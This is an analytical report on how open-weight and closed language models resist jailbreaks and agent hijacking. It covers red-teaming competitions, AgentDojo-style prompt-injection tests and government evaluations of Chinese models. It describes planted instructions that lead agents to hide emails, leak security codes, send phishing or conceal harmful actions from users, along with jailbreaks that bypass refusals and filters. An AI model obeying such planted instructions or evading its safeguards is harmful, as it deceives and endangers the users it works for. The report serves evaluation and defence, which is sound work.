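The leaderboard has no price for an open-weight model, but FAR.AI's work suggests roughly where one would rank. The public jailbreak that succeeded on every request to DeepSeek V4 Pro took 15 minutes of effort and would easily pass the 75% threshold. The requests differ from the leaderboard's, so the comparison is rough, but it places DeepSeek V4 Pro much closer to Grok 4.5 than to Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to write many of the leaderboard's harmful requests, then had open-weight models rate the technical ones because closed models often refused to.

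In one of the direct comparisons of open-weight and closed models, CAISI found that a common jailbreak made a DeepSeek model answer 94% of malicious requests and American models 8%. But some closed models do worse than some open-weight ones. On a July 2026 security index from F5 Labs (2026), where higher scores are better, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, while the closed models Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 scored 93.08 and 16.25. F5 sells AI security products, so it has an interest in low scores generally, but no obvious interest in Grok scoring lower than GLM.

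Newer closed models can also be jailbroken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt for a chemical weapons request succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 of them would succeed at least once about 34% of the time against Astra and 83% of the time against Neon.

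## Agent hijacking

A jailbreak requires a user who wants a harmful answer, but agent hijacking doesn't. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to check their inbox for urgent emails. One message looks like ordinary marketing but contains a planted instruction to mark the email about the contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that used this scenario.

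The user is the victim of agent hijacking and has done nothing wrong, as *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) points out. The planted instruction may also be harmless in itself, such as marking emails as read, which people often want assistants to do. Learning to refuse dangerous requests doesn't protect a model against such an instruction. The model has to recognise that it came from an email and not from the user. This is hard because agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data in a single input, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains.

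Agents that resist hijacking rarely do so by refusing. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 26,000 attacks on 19 undefended models. On average, about 80% of the attacks failed, but no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

Open weights also weaken safety less here than with jailbreaks. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can remove the refusals from a downloaded model. But the operator of an email assistant wants it to resist planted instructions, and an attacker who controls only an email can't change the model's weights, though they can test attacks on a downloaded copy.

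### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test framework that CAISI and Reflection AI later adapted. It simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. A user task might be to count today's appointments, and an attacker's task might be to send a security code to an outside address. The test plants the attacker's instruction somewhere the agent will look while doing the user's task, such as the text of an email. Pairing each user task with each attacker's task in the same environment gives

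40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

An ordinary program then checks what the agent did, for instance whether it sent the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided AI judges because a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The program scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, so it can record when an agent completes both. Researchers also run the user tasks without any attack to measure how capable the agent is.

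They need this baseline because a weak agent can look safe. An attack counts as successful only if the agent follows the planted instruction and then finishes the attacker's task:

attack success rate = (share of planted instructions followed) × (share of those tasks completed).

In a hypothetical example, one agent follows 80% of planted instructions but successfully carries out only 25% of those, so its attack success rate is 20%. A more capable agent follows only 25% but carries out 90% of those, for a rate of 22.5%. By this measure, the second agent looks slightly less safe, although it is much better at ignoring planted instructions.

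In their 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often fail at the attacker's task even when they attempt it. The same problem affects *I-HITL* (2026), which found open-weight Qwen and DeepSeek models significantly easier to hijack than closed models. The open-weight models sometimes tried to carry out the attacker's task and failed, so their measured rates understate how easily planted instructions sway them. Testers can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, as AgentDojo does, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent fails even then, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance.

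An agent can also get a low hijacking rate by ignoring outside data, including data the user needs. *SecFid* reports that one defence stopped about 98% of attacks but suppressed more than half of the harmless content.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Reflection AI ran its own version of AgentDojo on Beam and ten other open-weight models. Every model faced the same planted message, written as if it came from the user, in 949 test episodes. The table shows nine of the eleven models.

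| Open-weight model | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with a defensive prompt | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
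| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% |

Nemotron's low rate partly reflects weakness at completing tasks. In a second, similar test, it completed only 21.7% of user tasks when there was no attack. This explanation doesn't apply to the models at the top of the table.

This ranking differs a lot from rankings by refusal. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in CyberDualEval, but it almost never obeyed the planted message. gpt-oss-120b refused more of BioTIER's dangerous biology prompts than any other open-weight model tested, but it obeyed the message and finished the attacker's task in about a third of episodes. A developer can evidently train either refusal or resistance to planted messages well while neglecting the other.

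The near-zero rates are less reassuring than they look. The planted message is AgentDojo's public default, so developers could have trained their models against it. Real attackers would also try something else when it failed.

In January 2025, CAISI reported tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Experts from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so attackers may not need to know much about the setting.

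Repeating the attacks further raised their average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so in some cases the attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting each attacker task separately, because getting an agent to send an innocuous email is much less serious than getting it to run a malicious program.

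Beam did much worse against an attacker that adapted. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to test it with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few hijacking attempts worked, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

Developers' own figures are hard to compare because their tests differ in difficulty. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts in a browser test with safeguards off. The Claude model faced a much harder test, so these numbers don't show that GPT-5.5 is safer.

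### The red-teaming competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan worked with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI companies to run a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded (3.2%), including at least one against every model.

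The organisers later kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario for reuse. The number kept is a rough measure of how widely attackers succeeded against a model.

| Model | Kind | Success rate, where stated | Successful attacks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 8.5% | 344 |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | | 315 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open-weight | | 276 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | | 272 |
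| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | | 253 |
| SecAlign 70B | Open-weight | | 217 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 4.8% | 211 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | | 182 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 1.0% | 150 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 1.3% | 143 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 0.5% | 44 |

DeepSeek, SecAlign and Kimi can't read images, so they were not tested on the eight computer-use scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the last wave. Even with fewer scenarios, attackers succeeded more times against each open-weight model than against any Claude, GPT or Grok model. But Google's and Amazon's closed models did no better than the open-weight ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

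Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 kept attacks against every model. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 51% against Nova 1 Premier, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% against Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The set includes attacks that had already worked on the model being tested, which puts weak models at a disadvantage, but this explains little of the gap because attacks that had already worked on Qwen make up only about a tenth of the set. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus.

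Capability explains little of the difference in how easily models are hijacked. In the Gray Swan competition data that Davies presented, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Kimi K2, although both models score around 85% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Part of that difference comes from computer-use scenarios, where Gemini was especially weak and Kimi wasn't included.

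The competition is better evidence about training than most comparisons of open-weight and closed models, because the organisers asked providers to turn off filters and similar layers. In Anthropic's browser test, such layers cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

However, counting an attack as successful only if the model also hides the harmful action makes the gap between models look larger. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The published rates imply that Opus took it in about 2% of attempts and hid it in about a quarter of those. The attack success rate for Gemini was therefore 17 times that for Opus, but Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often.

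Meta's SecAlign method trains models specifically to resist planted instructions, which makes SecAlign 70B a useful test of fixed benchmarks. *SecFid* reports that two Llama models trained this way resisted 99.3% of the attacks in its benchmark, but human attackers still found at least 217 different attacks that worked on SecAlign 70B.

The competition's ranking of models is more trustworthy than its percentages, which aren't estimates of everyday risk. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. They also chose which models to attack, though the organisers hid the models' names and most models drew a similar number of attackers.

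### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in more than 50 simulated environments, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its 1,998 indirect attacks test hijacking, with an outsider trying to take control of an agent that is working for an honest user. The user is the attacker in the other 1,878, called direct attacks, which test misuse. The table groups the models by the software that runs them as agents.

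| Agent software | Model | Kind | User tasks completed without an attack | Indirect attack success | Direct attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 85.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
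| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 83.3% | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Chen and colleagues report that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, when run on OpenAI's software, complied with most attacks but often failed to finish them, which makes it seem safer than both closed models. In customer relationship management, it completed 4.2% of user tasks, and indirect attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time against it and 53.8% against GPT-5.4. In telecoms, where it was nearly as competent as GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time against it and 20.8% against GPT-5.4.

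Competence doesn't explain every result. On file-system tasks, gpt-oss-120b completed 61.7% of user tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 70.0% of the time when direct and 32.8% when indirect. GPT-5.4 completed 85.7% of user tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 84.0% of the time when direct and 37.5% when indirect. Dividing the attack rate by the share of user tasks completed doesn't correct for competence, because gpt-oss-120b completed more of the direct attackers' tasks (46.5%) than ordinary user tasks (36.2%). The attackers' tasks must have been easier for it in some way.

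The choice of attacks also favoured the open-weight models. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1 running on OpenAI's software, then reused them on the other agents. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same software probably share more of GPT-5.1's weaknesses than DeepSeek or Claude does.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-source models are more susceptible to direct misuse. They tested only two such models, and their conclusion rests on one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On OpenClaw, its direct misuse rate was 21 points higher than GPT-5.2's. But moving GPT-5.2 from OpenClaw to OpenAI's software raised its rate by 20 points, to within a point of DeepSeek's. The other open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had a lower rate than both GPT models when all three ran on the same software. The study is good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro was easy to misuse on OpenClaw, but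 it can't support a general claim about open-weight models.

The OpenClaw comparison is more informative because all three models completed most user tasks there. DeepSeek V4 Pro was six points easier to hijack than GPT-5.2 and 24 points easier than GPT-5.5.

### Overlap between open-weight and closed models

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task. All five models completed at least 87% of user tasks when there was no attack, so inability to do the tasks is unlikely to explain their scores. Attack success rates for the closed models were 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rates for the open-weight models were 12.9% for GLM-5, 17.4% for Kimi K2.5 and 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. GLM-5 was almost as resistant as the newer Claude model and clearly more resistant than the older one.

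In *I-HITL*, no attack succeeded against a Claude model, but the less advanced GPT and Gemini models were often easy to hijack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that a separate CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek models easier to hijack than leading American ones. Together, the tests suggest that the best closed models resist hijacking better than most open-weight models, but that the developer and the model's generation matter more than whether the weights are public.

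People who deploy open-weight agents can close some of the gap themselves. Reflection's defensive prompt, a short instruction to treat outside content as data, cut the success rate of its fixed attack on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. In *INFUSE*, a similar approach cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable cases, although it made some agents less useful. But these defences may fail against subtler attacks. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a prompt defence called Spotlight lowered DeepSeek V3.1's rate only from 23.2% to 22.1% and did not lower Kimi K2.5's.

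## US and UK government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI had replaced the US AI Safety Institute a month earlier. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the evaluations in the table all appeared under the name CAISI.

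| Published | Models | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks, harmful cyber and biology requests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) | Cyber capability, and whether safeguards stopped cyber tasks |
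| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability |

### DeepSeek against four American models

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

In the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

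R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. DeepSeek released its newest model, V3.1, about three months later, and it was more capable but less secure.

One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, although these results are often taken as evidence about open-weight models. CAISI's summary doesn't list the models behind the 8%. If it is a simple average that includes gpt-oss, then gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, because four rates that average 8% add up to 32%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models under public jailbreaks, which would put gpt-oss at no more than 12%. On either figure, gpt-oss resisted a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's models did.

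The hijacking comparison may have left out gpt-oss, since the summary refers there to "frontier" models rather than "reference" models. When Reflection AI later tested gpt-oss-120b, a fixed hijacking attack succeeded about a third of the time, so including the model would have raised the average hijacking rate for American models considerably.

CAISI's summary gives no rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so the 94% could reflect narrow coverage as well as weak robustness.

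### Ratios and base rates

"Twelve times more likely" can describe very different situations. The ratio is 12 whether two agents obey 12% and 1% of planted instructions or 96% and 8%. The weaker agent resists most attacks in the first case and almost none in the second. Switching to the stronger agent prevents 11 hijackings per 100 attacks in the first case and 88 in the second.

Press accounts of the full report include some of the missing rates. Ticong gives a rate for attempts to steal two-factor login codes, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a rate for phishing emails.

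| Comparison | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | 9 | 33 points |
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Undefined | 48 points |
| Answers malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | 12 | 86 points |
| Repeats misleading Chinese government narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 points |

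The hijacking gaps are therefore large in absolute terms but much smaller than the jailbreak gap, a difference that the similar ratios hide. For political narratives, the ratio instead makes the difference look larger than it is in absolute terms. CAISI's headline finding is that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading narratives as American ones, but V3.1 did so in only about one in eight answers in Chinese and one in twenty in English.

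Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. If the stronger model fails once in 100 attempts and the weaker one 12 times, one more failure by the stronger model halves the ratio from 12 to 6 but reduces the difference only from 11 to 10 percentage points. When the stronger model never fails, as with the phishing emails, the ratio is undefined.

If the twelvefold figure is the ratio of two average success rates, the American average was at most 8.3%, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The figure does not set a useful minimum for DeepSeek's average, which could have been 12% or 96%.

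### Hijacking tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 charts each model's attack success rate separately, which avoids the problem with ratios. It uses HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid malicious instructions in each of these three places and tested four attacker tasks that might harm the user, for 12 combinations in all.

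For each combination and each model, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on a set of development scenarios, then measured the success rate of the most effective one on a separate set. Each model therefore faced the public attacks that worked best against it, as it would against an attacker who had practised. HijackEval also records when an agent completes only part of the attacker's task, so an agent is less likely to look safe merely because it is incompetent.

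None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is a strong result for an open-weight model, but CAISI's earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that resisting public attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

CAISI therefore also used an automated red-teaming system, which searches for attacks tailored to each model. The system tested one candidate attack at a time, and CAISI tracked the success rate of the best attack found so far. That rate cannot fall as the search goes on, so the models are best compared by how quickly it rises. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the American closed models.

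CAISI ran this search five times per model, with one attacker task and one hiding place. The results suggest a ranking but are too limited to show how the models would compare on other tasks. CAISI therefore says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models.

### Malicious requests to GLM-5.2

The assessment's 30 malicious cyber requests cover planning attacks, developing exploits and payloads, carrying out sabotage, and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 fully complied with few of them, whether CAISI asked plainly or used the most effective public jailbreak.

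This result differs sharply from R1-0528's 94% under a jailbreak, although the two evaluations used different jailbreaks and perhaps different requests. A Chinese developer can evidently publish a model that refuses openly malicious cyber requests, even under well-known jailbreaks.

CAISI also measured how much useful detail the responses contained. It wrote a rubric for every question and calculated the percentage of request-relevant keywords that appeared in each response. This detects cases that a compliance score misses, where a model agrees to help but offers nothing specific, or opens with a refusal but still reveals much of the answer.

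The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's cyber responses less detailed, and jailbreaks often did the same in biology. A jailbreak may force a model into an odd format or role, which can make its answers vaguer. StrongREJECT found the same effect in 2024 with "empty" jailbreaks. Detail is also an imperfect measure, because a response with the right vocabulary can still be wrong. CAISI acknowledges that its biology benchmark assesses compliance and detail but not accuracy.

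GLM-5.2 was weaker in biology. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but it answered them much more often than the American models, with and without jailbreaks, and gave more detailed answers. The order was much the same in SecureBio's BioTIER results.

GLM-5.2's strong record on cyber requests did not extend to its work as an agent. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it or its provider's safeguards began to block further steps, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

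CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from assisting with cyber offence when a task is not framed as openly malicious. CAISI left the model's learned refusals intact, so even its good results set only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

### Provider filters on one side of the comparison

In every safety test in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left provider filters on for the American closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5) and added no filters to the open-weight models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6). It used a different setup to measure capability.

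| | Closed American models | Open-weight Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned refusals | On | On |
| Provider filters in safety tests | On | None added |
| Provider filters in capability tests | Off | None added |

The last row gives a rough check on what the filters contribute. CAISI also used ExploitBench as a capability test, running the closed models with only their learned refusals. Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. Training alone therefore did not stop the closed models from doing a great deal of exploit work. Any advantage they have over GLM-5.2 in refusing the ten exploit tasks probably comes mainly from filters, much as Saebo and colleagues found in CyberDualEval.

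CAISI published no similar check for the 30 malicious requests, the biology questions or the hijacking tests, so the gap between American and Chinese models on those tests could come from filters, training or both.

CAISI included the closed model Opus 4.6, whose cyber capabilities it considers similar to GLM-5.2's, so a safety gap between the two is hard to attribute to a large difference in hacking skill. A comparison with only the newest American models would mix differences in safety with general progress.

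### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The assessment reported no refusal rate and no tests of openly malicious requests.

The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot still planned to release the weights by the 27th. They say K3's "hosting setup" restricted them to a few tests, so they may have used a copy hosted by someone else. If that host ran filters, the filters did not stop the model either.

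Most of the assessment concerns K3's capabilities on tasks it attempted. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

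The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two most reliable |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | |

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. That success still shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

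The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off in these tests. The assessment therefore compares skill fairly, but it doesn't show whether closed models' safeguards would have intervened where K3's failed to. In practice, someone who wants help with a cyberattack might get more from K3 than from a stronger closed model whose provider blocks the requests.

The capability of open-weight models also affects how long closed models' safeguards remain useful. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI reached the same conclusion from its own tests. If open-weight models gain such skills within about four months of closed models, a filter on a closed model mainly gives defenders time to fix their systems.

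Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By early December, NIST's list of CAISI updates included no assessment of a later Chinese model.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also ran their own tests. They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on. Independent replication would be valuable because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and the comparison again sets a closed model with its full protections against an open-weight one.

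This result is much worse than GLM-5.2's low compliance under the best of 30 public jailbreaks. Z.ai may have weakened its safeguards between versions, or Anthropic may have used more effective techniques or less obviously malicious tasks. Running CAISI's 30 requests on GLM-5.3 would help separate these explanations. The CyberDualEval results can't separate them because those requests stated no criminal purpose.

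### Criticism of the 2025 report

Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models that refuse fewer requests, published the most detailed attack on the DeepSeek evaluation, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" meant to protect American companies. He still accepts the finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes it to DeepSeek spending less on safety training.

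The complaint about politics is fair when applied to how the report was presented. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one Chinese company can't support a claim about foreign AI in general. The centre's current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, so the centre has an institutional interest in the outcome.

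But political framing does not make the measurements wrong. CAISI has since published results that favour Chinese models, which an agency producing propaganda would have had little reason to do. In 2025 it reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, which made it harder to pick unflattering ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment also praises that model's resistance to hijacking.

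Hartford's best argument is that the report counts downloads while warning about national security, without distinguishing between ways of hosting the model. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to servers in China. People who download the weights can keep everything on their own machines, and people who use another company's servers depend on that company's privacy rules.

The announcement warns of risks to developers, consumers and national security without explaining which risks apply to which kind of use. For the security tests, Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. This can apply only to DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights. It does mean that the hijacking and jailbreak results describe the downloaded models that Hartford defends. A company that hosts R1-0528 on its own servers avoids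 sending data to China, but a malicious email could still hijack its agent.

Someone who runs the model only for private conversation faces much less risk. The conversation contains no instructions planted by attackers, and the user gains nothing from jailbreak resistance, which mainly protects other people.

Hartford also stresses that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or hidden data collection in the weights. Hartford is right about the weights, but is mostly rebutting online rumours, because CAISI's announcement doesn't allege any of these things. The announcement does mention stolen credentials, but they were fake ones that hijacked agents gave away in a simulation.

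Hartford's criticism that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is partly right. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but one open-weight comparison is too few to show whether DeepSeek was unusual. Hartford separately calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving test results. In Cisco's later tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against both Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 than against DeepSeek V3.1, which supports Hartford's view that the problem extends beyond DeepSeek.

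CAISI could also have tested older American models, as Hartford suggests, to distinguish a lack of effort from a time lag. It partly addressed this by including Opus 4.6 in the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI did not test American models for pro-American bias, so the political results show only how far each model repeats one government's narratives.

Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, but developers also can't train their models on the questions. The secrecy is less worrying here because other researchers' tests, Cisco's jailbreak test of R1 and FAR.AI's of DeepSeek V4 Pro, make a very high rate believable, though they don't confirm the exact figure of 94%.

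CAISI's choice of models is a bigger limitation, which Hartford doesn't mention. Its mandate requires it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, most of which are open-weight, while nearly all the American models it compares them with are closed. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from the developers' country, their decision to publish weights, their budgets or their filters. Adding American open-weight models such as Nemotron and Beam, and European ones from Mistral, would help separate the effects of nationality and openness.

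## Safety evaluations by Chinese institutions

Chinese institutions also test Chinese and Western models together. Where they measure the same thing as American and British evaluators, they mostly get similar results. For example, Claude models are among the hardest to jailbreak, and DeepSeek's R1 is very easy to jailbreak when run without filters. The clearest disagreements come from different definitions. Chinese rules treat some political answers as unsafe, and some Chinese reports use "risk" to mean what a model can do, without separately measuring whether it would refuse.

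### DeepSeek's tests with and without filters

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's Nature paper on its R1 reasoning model, reports tests of R1 and the older V3 with and without the "risk control system" that protects DeepSeek's own service. The system compares each user message with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and V3 decides whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then retract the answer.

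DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for 1,120 in all. For the jailbreak test, it combined these questions with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a rejection. A safe response had to address the question and warn the user about the ethical risk.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
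|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 (closed) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

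The risk control system cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks by about 82 percentage points. With the system on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions. This may be partly because jailbreak texts contain more of the listed keywords. The safety standards also include an instruction for V3 to watch for manipulation.

The Western models' scores reflect any filters their providers run, so the fair comparison for someone choosing between online services is R1 with risk control. That version did better under jailbreaks than any Western model in the table. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without risk control, which did far worse than all of them.

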